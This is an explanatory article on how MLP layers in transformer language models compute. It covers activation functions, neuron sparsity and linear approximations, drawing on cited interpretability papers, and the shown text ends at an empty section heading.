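# How MLP Neurons in Transformers Compute: Linear, Polynomial, Switching and Superposition Accounts

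## What does an MLP layer compute, and what would count as describing it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector, which is why researchers call it the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

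Every transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer (many papers say "feed-forward layer"), processes each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard design as 8d² MLP parameters per layer and 4d² attention parameters, where d is the length of the residual-stream vector. The MLP therefore holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters. Its formula fits on one line, but researchers still describe what it does in several incompatible ways.

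### The formula

The plain version is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream at one position, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The matrix W_in turns x into a longer vector, usually with 4d entries, and b_in shifts each entry. The activation function σ then applies the same nonlinear function to each entry separately, and W_out maps the result back to d entries, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, whose value is called its pre-activation before σ and its activation after σ.

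Without σ, there would be little to explain. The two matrices would merge into one, A = W_out W_in, and the layer would become the affine map Ax + b, a matrix multiplication plus a constant (Balogh, 2026, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*).

Most models use one of three activation functions. ReLU is max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, but in between it dips slightly below zero. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) gives its derivative as Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. The derivative is zero near z = −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17. SiLU, also called Swish, is z times the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−z). It has the same shape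 with a deeper dip, to about −0.28 near z = −1.28. When the pre-activation is negative, a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero, but a GELU or SiLU neuron still contributes a little, so any count of "active" neurons in a GELU or SiLU model depends on a chosen threshold.

Most recent models use a gated MLP instead, which has two input matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now computes two linear functions of x, one through the gate matrix G and one through the up matrix U, applies σ to the gate value, and multiplies the two results. The layer is called SwiGLU when σ is SiLU and GeGLU when σ is GELU. Without σ, it is a bilinear layer, whose output is exactly quadratic in x.

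*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced the gated forms to transformers. It compared versions of one text-to-text model that differed only in their MLP layers. The gated versions had a third fewer neurons (2,048 instead of 3,072) to offset the parameters added by their third matrix. On held-out text, the average loss was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with Swish, so a smoother activation function alone did not help. The gated versions SwiGLU and GeGLU reached 1.636 and 1.633. The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, reached 1.648, well below ReLU. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the multiplication, though Shazeer offered no explanation for it.

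GPT-2, which much interpretability research still uses, has the plain form with GELU. Most later models with published designs use SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its own model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that SiLU is the only component all five share.

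There are exceptions. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 design has no separate gate and uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which is equivalent to a gated neuron whose two readings are the same. According to *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026), a separate gate allows independent readings, while omitting it allows a wider layer for the same number of parameters. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared the two designs in one architecture and found that SwiGLU had up to 1% lower training loss but took up to 5% more compute to run. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a 314-billion-parameter model, describes layers with PolyNorm, an activation made of normalised powers of its input. Kimi K3 keeps the gate but bounds it. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its neurons compute 4·tanh(g/4)·sigmoid(g) times 25·tanh(u/25), where g and u are the gate and up readings. This is nearly SwiGLU for small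 readings, and no activation can exceed 100 in absolute value.

Many large models, including Kimi K3, are now mixtures of experts. They replace the single MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 such experts per layer, each with 3,072 neurons. The router picks 16 of these, and two additional experts run on every token. About 55,000 of the 2.76 million neurons in a layer therefore take part in processing a given token, and the activation function may switch off some of those. Each expert is still an ordinary gated MLP, so the formula above applies to it unchanged.

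### Reading, scaling, writing

The matrix formula hides a simpler picture. Write r_i for row i of W_in, b_i for its bias and w_i for column i of W_out. Then the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(r_i · x + b_i) w_i + b_out

Neuron i takes the dot product of x with its read vector r_i and applies the activation function. It then multiplies its write vector w_i by the result and adds this to the layer's output. Neurons within a layer interact only through this addition.

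A layer small enough to work by hand has a two-dimensional input, three ReLU neurons and no output bias. For the input x = (2, 1):

| Neuron | Read vector | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation | Write vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

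For the input (2, 1), the output is (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). For the input (1, 2), neuron 2 turns off, neuron 3 turns on, and the output is (3, 1). An affine map would send the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs, which here is (2.5, 1.5). But at the midpoint of these inputs, (1.5, 1.5), only neuron 1 is on, and the output is (2, 0).

This view of the layer comes largely from Geva and colleagues, who called the read vectors keys and the write vectors values. They proposed that the layer resembles a memory, in which an input that matches a key retrieves its value in proportion to the match. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 text beginnings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to find patterns that recurred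 in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the texts. Patterns in lower layers were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, while those in upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

The evidence about values is thinner. Geva and colleagues converted each write vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that followed in the neuron's strongest example. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. A layer also doesn't usually retrieve a single memory, since in at least about 68% of cases its top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. And the 25 training texts that activate a neuron most strongly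 don't show what it contributes at ordinary strengths. The sum is exact algebra, but the claim that each term in it has a readable meaning is a separate, empirical one.

Gated neurons are harder to describe because each has two read vectors, gate and up. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that such a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the gate reading is 3 and the up reading is −2, the SwiGLU activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its write vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add its own. If the gate reading is −1 and the up reading is still −2, the activation is weakly positive, about 0.5, because SiLU is slightly negative at −1. Flipping the signs of both the up vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the sign of the write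 vector has no meaning by itself. Working out which tokens a neuron "promotes" from W_down therefore requires the up vector as well.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared the directions neurons read with the directions they write, in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median cosine between a neuron's up vector and its write vector is positive in early layers and negative in the last ones, so early neurons tend to reinforce a direction they respond to, while late ones tend to remove it.

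### Why the neuron axes are special

It makes sense to describe a layer's 4,096 neurons one by one because σ acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes matters. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pre-activations by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the function depends on which axes ReLU is applied along. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. In a gated MLP, the entry-by-entry product also makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, even without σ.

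The residual stream has no such axes in theory. Everything that enters or leaves it passes through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and put the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that in an MLP layer the rotation cancels before σ is applied, and the output matrix restores it afterwards. The common RMSNorm version of normalisation allows this because it only divides by the vector's length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, but a small change to the neighbouring matrices can account for that. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates whole language models in this way so that their numbers fit into four bits, and the rotation itself leaves the model's output unchanged.

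Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked the theory on a 200-million-parameter model. A random rotation changed its test loss of about 3.02 by less than a new random seed would. Yet in a typical layer of the trained model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates carried extreme values, so the axes did not all behave alike. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back yields the same model as training without the rotation if one uses plain gradient descent, but a different model if one uses Adam.

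In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single residual-stream coordinates of one model to those of another over 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the native axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. Training therefore makes the residual stream's axes slightly different from arbitrary directions, while the axes in the middle of the MLP layer are part of the function the layer computes.

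The choice of basis affects how many components a description needs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and needed about 100 times fewer neuron activations than coordinates of the MLP output. A privileged basis is a reason to look at neurons first, but it does not guarantee that each neuron stands for a single thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

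### What a description has to get right

The weights describe the layer completely, but GPT-2 Medium, where d is 1,024, has about 8.4 million of them per layer, and nobody learns much from reading them. A useful description is shorter or better organised, and usually loses some information. Researchers have several ways to check what is lost.

The most direct is to compare outputs. Suppose a surrogate, a simpler function standing in for the layer, produces ŷ where the layer produces y, and let ȳ be the layer's average output. Then, with sums over many tokens,

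R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

is the fraction of variance that the surrogate explains. Many papers report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained, FVU = 1 − R². A surrogate that always returns the average scores an R² of 0.

Another way is to put the surrogate into the model and look at the predictions. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and a 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to a rise of about 0.01 in loss. KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, regardless of which token actually came next. If p is the original next-token distribution and q the altered one, it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two agree.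 The difference matters because a surrogate can lower the model's perplexity, in which case it has improved the predictions but has not copied the layer. Balogh found this at 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium when sending some tokens through a linear surrogate.

We can also test whether a description correctly predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input. The layer's Jacobian at a point, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate, gives this response. For the plain MLP it is W_out D W_in, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of σ at each neuron's pre-activation. In the three-neuron example at (2, 1), neurons 1 and 2 have slope 1 and neuron 3 has slope 0, so the Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (2, −2). Raising the first input coordinate by 0.1 moves the output by (0.1, 0.2). At (1, 2) the rows are (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and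 the same change moves the output by (0, −0.1).

A description that names the important parts can be tested by ablation, which means setting components to zero or to their average value and seeing what changes. Zero is simpler, but it can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Arora and colleagues replace everything outside a proposed set of neurons with its average and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They call this faithfulness, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with everything ablated. They then ablate the set itself, and if the behaviour persists, the set was incomplete.

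These tests can disagree even for a single ReLU neuron. Suppose its pre-activation z follows a standard normal distribution. The best straight-line fit to its output, 0.5z + 0.40, explains 73% of the variance. But the line's slope is 0.5 everywhere, while the neuron's is either 0 or 1, so the line mispredicts the effect of a small change in z at every point.

A surrogate can also have a high R² and still ruin the model's predictions. Suppose a layer's output has two coordinates. One has variance 99 and no later component uses it. The other is +1 or −1 with equal frequency and determines which of two candidate next tokens gets a probability of 98%. A surrogate that copies the first coordinate and replaces the second with its average of zero has an R² of 0.99, but the model now gives each candidate a probability of 50%. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions is 0.60, and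 if the original probabilities were accurate, perplexity rises from 1.10 to 2.

Real networks produce milder versions of this. Belrose and Rigg tracked linear and quadratic fits to a small image classifier during training. In the first few hundred steps the FVU fell, as if the network were becoming simpler, but the KL divergence did not. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) kept only the ten most active neurons per token in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Those ten explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output, yet simple classifiers recognising properties of the text, such as sentiment, from their activations scored 0.77, against 0.83 with all neurons. But a randomly initialised transformer, which has learned nothing, scored 0.80, so the 0.77 is weak evidence that ten neurons hold nearly everything that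 matters.

### Five candidate descriptions

In the linear description, multiplying the input by a single matrix gives most of the layer's output, and the activation function adds a correction. Balogh fits such a matrix to the inputs and outputs of individual layers in six models and measures how perplexity changes when the matrix replaces the layer.

The polynomial description adds products of input coordinates, such as x₁x₂, to the linear terms. Belrose and Rigg compute the best coefficients from the weights, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

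A ReLU layer can also be described exactly in linear pieces, since it is affine as long as the same neurons stay on. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) above lie in different pieces. With thousands of neurons, the number of pieces makes this description difficult.

Describing neurons as switches means recording which ones are on for a given token and ignoring how strongly each one fires. If the model's predictions stay about the same without that information, the layer works much like a set of yes-or-no detectors.

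According to the superposition account, the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several features. Supporters of this account therefore look for the features by training replacements for the layer, such as transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few units active at a time.

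## How many neurons are active at once, and does the strength of activation matter?

An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, and a neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to it. If most activations are zero for a given token, a short list of neurons is enough to describe the layer's output for that token. The length of the list depends on the model and, in most current models, on what one counts as active.

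### Counting zeros in ReLU models

A ReLU layer with random weights has about half its neurons active on any input, since a random pre-activation is as likely to be positive as negative. Training lowers that share. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained T5-Base, a text model with 24 layers of 3,072 ReLU neurons each. After training, an average of 2.7% of neurons, or about 83 per layer, had a non-zero activation for a given token. The sparsest layer averaged 1.1% and the densest 12.0%.

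Later models with exact zeros are sparse too, though usually less so. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter gated model with ReLU on the gate and found that 911 of 5,632 neurons, or 16%, were active on average. Squared ReLU is zero wherever ReLU is. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 93% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU, and 82% in a 162-million-parameter model, up from about 50% when training began.

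Cetin and colleagues then added an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the average size of the activations. A mild penalty reduced the average number of active neurons to fewer than 30 out of 5,632. Accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for a conventional model. So these tasks required far fewer neurons than the 911 that were active without the penalty.

The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens. In the penalised model, some tokens activated more than ten times as many neurons as the layer's average. Fragments such as "nih" and "doesn", whose continuation is easy to guess, activated the fewest. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated among the most. The first few tokens of a text, which have little context before them, also activated many neurons.

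Depth has no consistent effect on how many neurons are active. In T5, a larger share of neurons was active in the first and last few layers than in the middle, whereas in the model of Cetin and colleagues the first two layers had the smallest share. Larger models tend to have a smaller percentage of active neurons, though not always a smaller number. Li and colleagues found that wider layers had a smaller percentage of active neurons but a larger number of them. With the L1 penalty, Cetin and colleagues found that the number also fell, from 39 in a model of 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one of 2 billion.

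### Dead neurons and always-on neurons

Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of T5 over 409,600 tokens and found that every neuron fired at least occasionally. A few fired on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than one in ten. The average of 3% therefore doesn't come from the same few neurons firing on every token.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found a different pattern in a six-layer model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. They measured the share of neurons that fired on a single token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the first layer, the shares were 4.1%, 12.2% and 13.3%. In the last layer, they were 3.0%, 58.0% and 95.6%. Both layers use few neurons on a single token, but the first reuses a small group across tokens, while the last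 uses nearly all of its neurons over the batch.

About 87% of the first layer's neurons were therefore silent for the whole batch. A batch of that size can't prove a neuron is dead, since the least active neuron in T5's first layer fired on only about one token in 100,000. But sample size doesn't explain the difference between the two models, because 99% of the T5 neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens. With a third of the learning rate, 37% of the neurons in Wild and Anderson's first layer were active per batch instead of 13%, so training settings have some effect.

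They also tested whether the model needed the silent neurons. At step 50,000 of a million, they permanently zeroed every neuron that had been silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and the model still reached the same accuracy. Zeroing the same number at random made performance collapse. But a new model trained with only as many neurons per layer as an earlier run had ended up using did substantially worse, and a similar share of its neurons again went unused. The surplus neurons may therefore be useful early in training, even if the finished model can do without them.

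At the other extreme, some neurons are active on most tokens. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, found seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fire on about 75% of tokens on average. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of channels in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose activation stays high and steady across four dissimilar prompts. A neuron with a steady activation adds nearly the same vector to every token's representation, so we learn little about a particular token from seeing that the neuron is active on it.

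### Choosing a rule when nothing is exactly zero

Counting zeros doesn't show how many SwiGLU neurons are active, because their activations are almost never exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* measured a model whose experts contain both SwiGLU and squared-ReLU neurons. About 86% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0.00% of the SwiGLU activations. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which SwiGLU activations are large enough to count as active.

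Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compare three. Top-k keeps the k activations largest in absolute value. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total. Max-p keeps every activation at least p times as large as the largest one. A fixed threshold is a fourth option. Suppose a layer has six neurons with activations 4, −2, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2:

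| Rule | Neurons counted as active |
|---|---|
| Not exactly zero | 6 |
| Above a threshold of 0.1 | 4 (4, 1, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Max-p with p = 0.25 | 3 (4, −2, 1) |
| Top-p with p = 0.75 | 2 (4, −2) |
| Top-k | whatever k is |

The threshold here misses −2, the second-largest contribution by magnitude. Missing negative activations is harmless in a GELU model, where they never fall below −0.17, but not in a gated model. Top-k assigns the same number of active neurons to every token, so it can't show that "Vermont" needs more of them than "nih". With max-p, one extreme activation can raise the cutoff above all the others.

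Whether Balogh's seven neurons count as "usually on" depends on the activation threshold. They fire on 79% of tokens at a threshold of 0.01, 75% at 0.1 and 23% at 1.0.

In gated models, one can rank neurons by the gate value, the up value or their product. A neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up value of 20 ranks below one with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 0.1 when ranked by gate, but its product is ten times as large. The layer uses the product, but as *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out, the product is available only after the model has done both input multiplications, so neither can be skipped. Methods meant to save computation therefore often select neurons by one factor alone, and their sparsity figures are not comparable with figures for the product.

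### How many activations a model can lose

A more practical definition counts a neuron as inactive if setting it to zero does no harm. Szatkowski and colleagues applied top-p to every MLP layer at once and measured the largest share of activations they could zero while keeping 99% of a model's average accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks. For Gemma 3, this share rose with size, from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. It was 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, with 71% at 3 billion parameters and 66% at 32 billion. These figures are for zeroing the product of gate and up. When the researchers zeroed gate values instead, the share for Gemma 3 was only 23% to 53%.

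Further training also changes the result. The instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma tolerated 84%. The tolerable share also varied considerably between tasks, so a level that is safe on one benchmark may hurt performance on another.

Perplexity gives a finer picture than task accuracy. *Partial Gating* reports it for a 1.03-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 576 SwiGLU neurons per expert, keeping only the largest activations:

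| Neurons kept per expert | Share zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0% | 13.970 |
| 346 | 40% | 13.988 |
| 288 | 50% | 14.020 |
| 204 | 65% | 14.175 |
| 144 | 75% | 14.554 |
| 115 | 80% | 14.963 |

Zeroing half of the activations raises perplexity by 0.4%, and zeroing 80% raises it by 7%. The increase is smooth, with no threshold separating unimportant neurons from important ones.

A trained SwiGLU model thus depends on a larger share of its neurons than a ReLU model, and swapping the activation function after training doesn't remove this dependence. *Stochastic activations* (2025) switched a 1.5-billion-parameter model from SiLU to ReLU and fine-tuned it. About 80% of its activations became zero, but its quality was no longer competitive. Choosing between the two functions at random during earlier training largely prevented the loss of quality.

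Much smaller sets of neurons can work with a correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat roughly the 50 largest activations as "on", counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. That is about 0.5% of the 10,240 neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B. Without a correction, the pruned layers had an FVU above 1, worse than always returning the average output. After they trained a linear map to adjust the pruned output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the FVU remained much higher. The map receives only the surviving neurons' output, so these neurons must hold much of the information that the predictions depend on.

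### Why training makes neurons fall silent

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity arises because text and images have structure that a few active detectors can summarise. They trained an image transformer with random labels, and then with random pixels in place of images. In both cases, fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer. To check whether the network was sparse because it had spare capacity, they trained it on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that no example repeated. The middle layers became denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, but remained far below the initial 50%.

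They proposed that the cause lies in the first steps of training, and proved a result for a simplified case. Suppose a network's output is f = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j is the activation of ReLU neuron j and v_j its write vector, and the loss is ½‖f − y‖² for a target y. For an active neuron i, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

v_i · (f − y) = a_i‖v_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (v_i · v_j) − v_i · y

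At the start of training, the write vectors are random, with mean zero, and unrelated to each other and to the target, so the last two terms average zero and the first is positive. Gradient descent therefore tends to lower the activation of every active neuron, because a random write vector mostly adds noise to the output. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models.

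The argument stops applying once the write vectors have begun to fit the targets, so it explains the direction of the initial change but not why T5 settles at 2.7% or another model at 16%. It also doesn't explain dead neurons. In Wild and Anderson's model, few neurons shut off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did afterwards. They therefore doubt the usual explanation, that an unusually large update accidentally pushes a neuron below zero for good.

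### Does one neuron mean different things at different strengths?

The strength of an activation scales the write vector, so it always affects the output. Balogh found that the exact activations explained 36% of the variance in how large a nonlinear correction GPT-2's last layer makes, and on/off values only 22%. (Whether the on/off pattern decides which tokens need that correction is a question for the section on switches.)

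A bolder idea is that a neuron represents one concept at moderate activation and another at high activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, using labelled texts such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business or technology. For each neuron and topic, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation and assigned the range μ ± 2.5σ to that topic. They then tried to erase a topic from the model, either by setting the chosen neurons to zero on every input or by zeroing each neuron only when its activation fell within the topic's range.

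When applied to 30% of the neurons in one late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, both methods cut accuracy on news articles about the target topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when the neurons were always zeroed and by 48 points when they were zeroed only within certain activation ranges. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the neurons were always zeroed and to 8.0 with ranges.

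This evidence is weaker than it seems. Haider and colleagues describe the ranges of different topics as having limited overlap, but if that held for most of the neurons they masked, erasing one topic would hardly affect the others. Instead, it lowered performance on the others by 48 points. Range masking also alters fewer values by design, which could account for some of its advantage. Most importantly, the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's final hidden state (the residual stream), not the hidden units of an MLP. Those coordinates take positive and negative values in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while most activations in an MLP layer are near zero. The study therefore does not show whether MLP neurons divide their range this way.

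### Why rare firing is not enough for a single meaning

Sparse firing does not show that a neuron detects a single concept. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens fires 10,000 times in a million tokens, which is enough to cover ten unrelated properties that each occur 1,000 times. In the random-pixel experiment, the network became sparse even though the images contained no objects or concepts to detect.

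Looking only at strong activations can hide polysemanticity. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined 128 units of image-recognition networks across their whole range of activation and found about 85% of them polysemantic. Earlier work, using only the highest activations, had put the figure at 31%. Shabalin and Piotrowski see a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but its more ordinary ones fall into several distinct groups.

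## How much of the layer's work is linear?

Even a sparse layer can have hundreds of active neurons on a token. Each neuron is nonlinear, but the sum of their contributions could still be close to the output of a single matrix multiplication. Researchers test this in two ways, which measure different things.

A global linear surrogate approximates the layer's output as ŷ = Wx + b, using the same matrix W and constant vector b for every input. Researchers usually choose W and b by least squares, which minimises the squared distance between ŷ and the layer's real output over a sample of tokens. If the fit is good on new tokens, the layer is close to linear on text of that kind.

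A local linearisation uses a different matrix for each input. Around a point x₀, the first-order Taylor expansion is

MLP(x) ≈ MLP(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀)

where J is the Jacobian. Every smooth function has such an expansion, so finding one is no evidence that the layer is linear. What matters is how far from x₀ it stays accurate. For the three-neuron layer in the first section, the expansion at (2, 1) predicts an output of (2, −2) at (1, 2), where the true output is (3, 1).

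### What a local linearisation can show

Local linearisation helps to trace an output back to its causes. Suppose we want to explain n · MLP(x), the amount by which the layer pushes along a direction n, such as the one that favours "she" over "he". If the layer were a matrix W, this would equal (Wᵀn) · x, so Wᵀn would be the input direction that matters. Because an MLP layer is nonlinear, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) replace W with the layer's Jacobian at x₀, which gives J(x₀)ᵀn. A small change to x₀ has the most effect along this direction, but the direction may differ at another input.

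*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a seemingly much stronger result. For a given prompt, its matrices reproduce the final output vector of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million. The method freezes the nonlinear factors at their values for that prompt. In a SwiGLU layer, it holds each neuron's gate output constant and lets only the up reading vary. For the earlier example neuron, with a gate reading of 3 and an up reading of −2, the frozen factor is about 2.86, which gives the correct activation. But if the gate reading rises to 3.1, the real activation falls by about 0.2, while the frozen version predicts no change.

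Golden notes that the match holds only at the original input, not at nearby inputs. For any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output, so an exact match at one point doesn't make the model linear. The matrices are still informative about that prompt. Golden found that a few directions dominated the matrices, and that many of these directions corresponded to words related to the predicted token.

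*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests larger changes. It trains two sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector as a few active learned features, one on the input and one on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-410m. The researchers lowered one active input feature by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, and compared the change in each active output feature with the change predicted from the Jacobian. The two nearly matched in 97.7% of the pairs of input and output features. However, the training penalised large Jacobian entries, so many pairs presumably had almost no connection, and a pair with no change counts as a match. The researchers also found that the relations between input and output features were more linear with this training than with ordinary sparse autoencoders.

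*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the Jacobians of whole transformer layers in Gemma-2-2B at different inputs. A few directions dominate each Jacobian, and the singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) follow nearly the same curve across samples. But two matrices with the same singular values can stretch different directions, so this alone doesn't justify using one matrix for every input.

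### How well one matrix fits

Some of the highest linearity figures come from measurements that include the residual stream. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) fitted linear maps between the vectors at successive layers, and these maps explained about 0.99 of the variance. If a layer adds an unpredictable vector with 1% of the stream's variance, copying the input unchanged already scores 0.99. When the paper scored only what each layer added to the stream, linearity dropped considerably.

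Fits to the MLP output alone vary much more. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained in BERT. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) computed the exact least-squares map for every MLP layer of three small models and measured R² on held-out tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m, which use GELU, and llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU. All three have 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

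| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

No single figure for the linearity of MLP layers could summarise this table. The pattern seems to depend on the model rather than the text, since *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles gave nearly the same profiles as Wikipedia (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99).

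A layer can also have a high R² when the linear fit is good for only a small part of its output. GPT-2's layer 2 has an R² of 0.996, but one output direction has such a large variance that predicting it well is nearly enough to produce that score. The median output coordinate has an R² of only 0.16. In Pythia's layer 0, the overall R² is 0.92 and the median coordinate's is 0.89, so most of the output is close to linear.

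The measured R² also depends on how the linear map is fitted. Whipp trained one for GPT-2's layer 1 by gradient descent and got an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scores 0.95. Gradient descent is slow here because a few input directions vary far more than the rest. The lower score alone would make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear.

### What it costs to replace one layer

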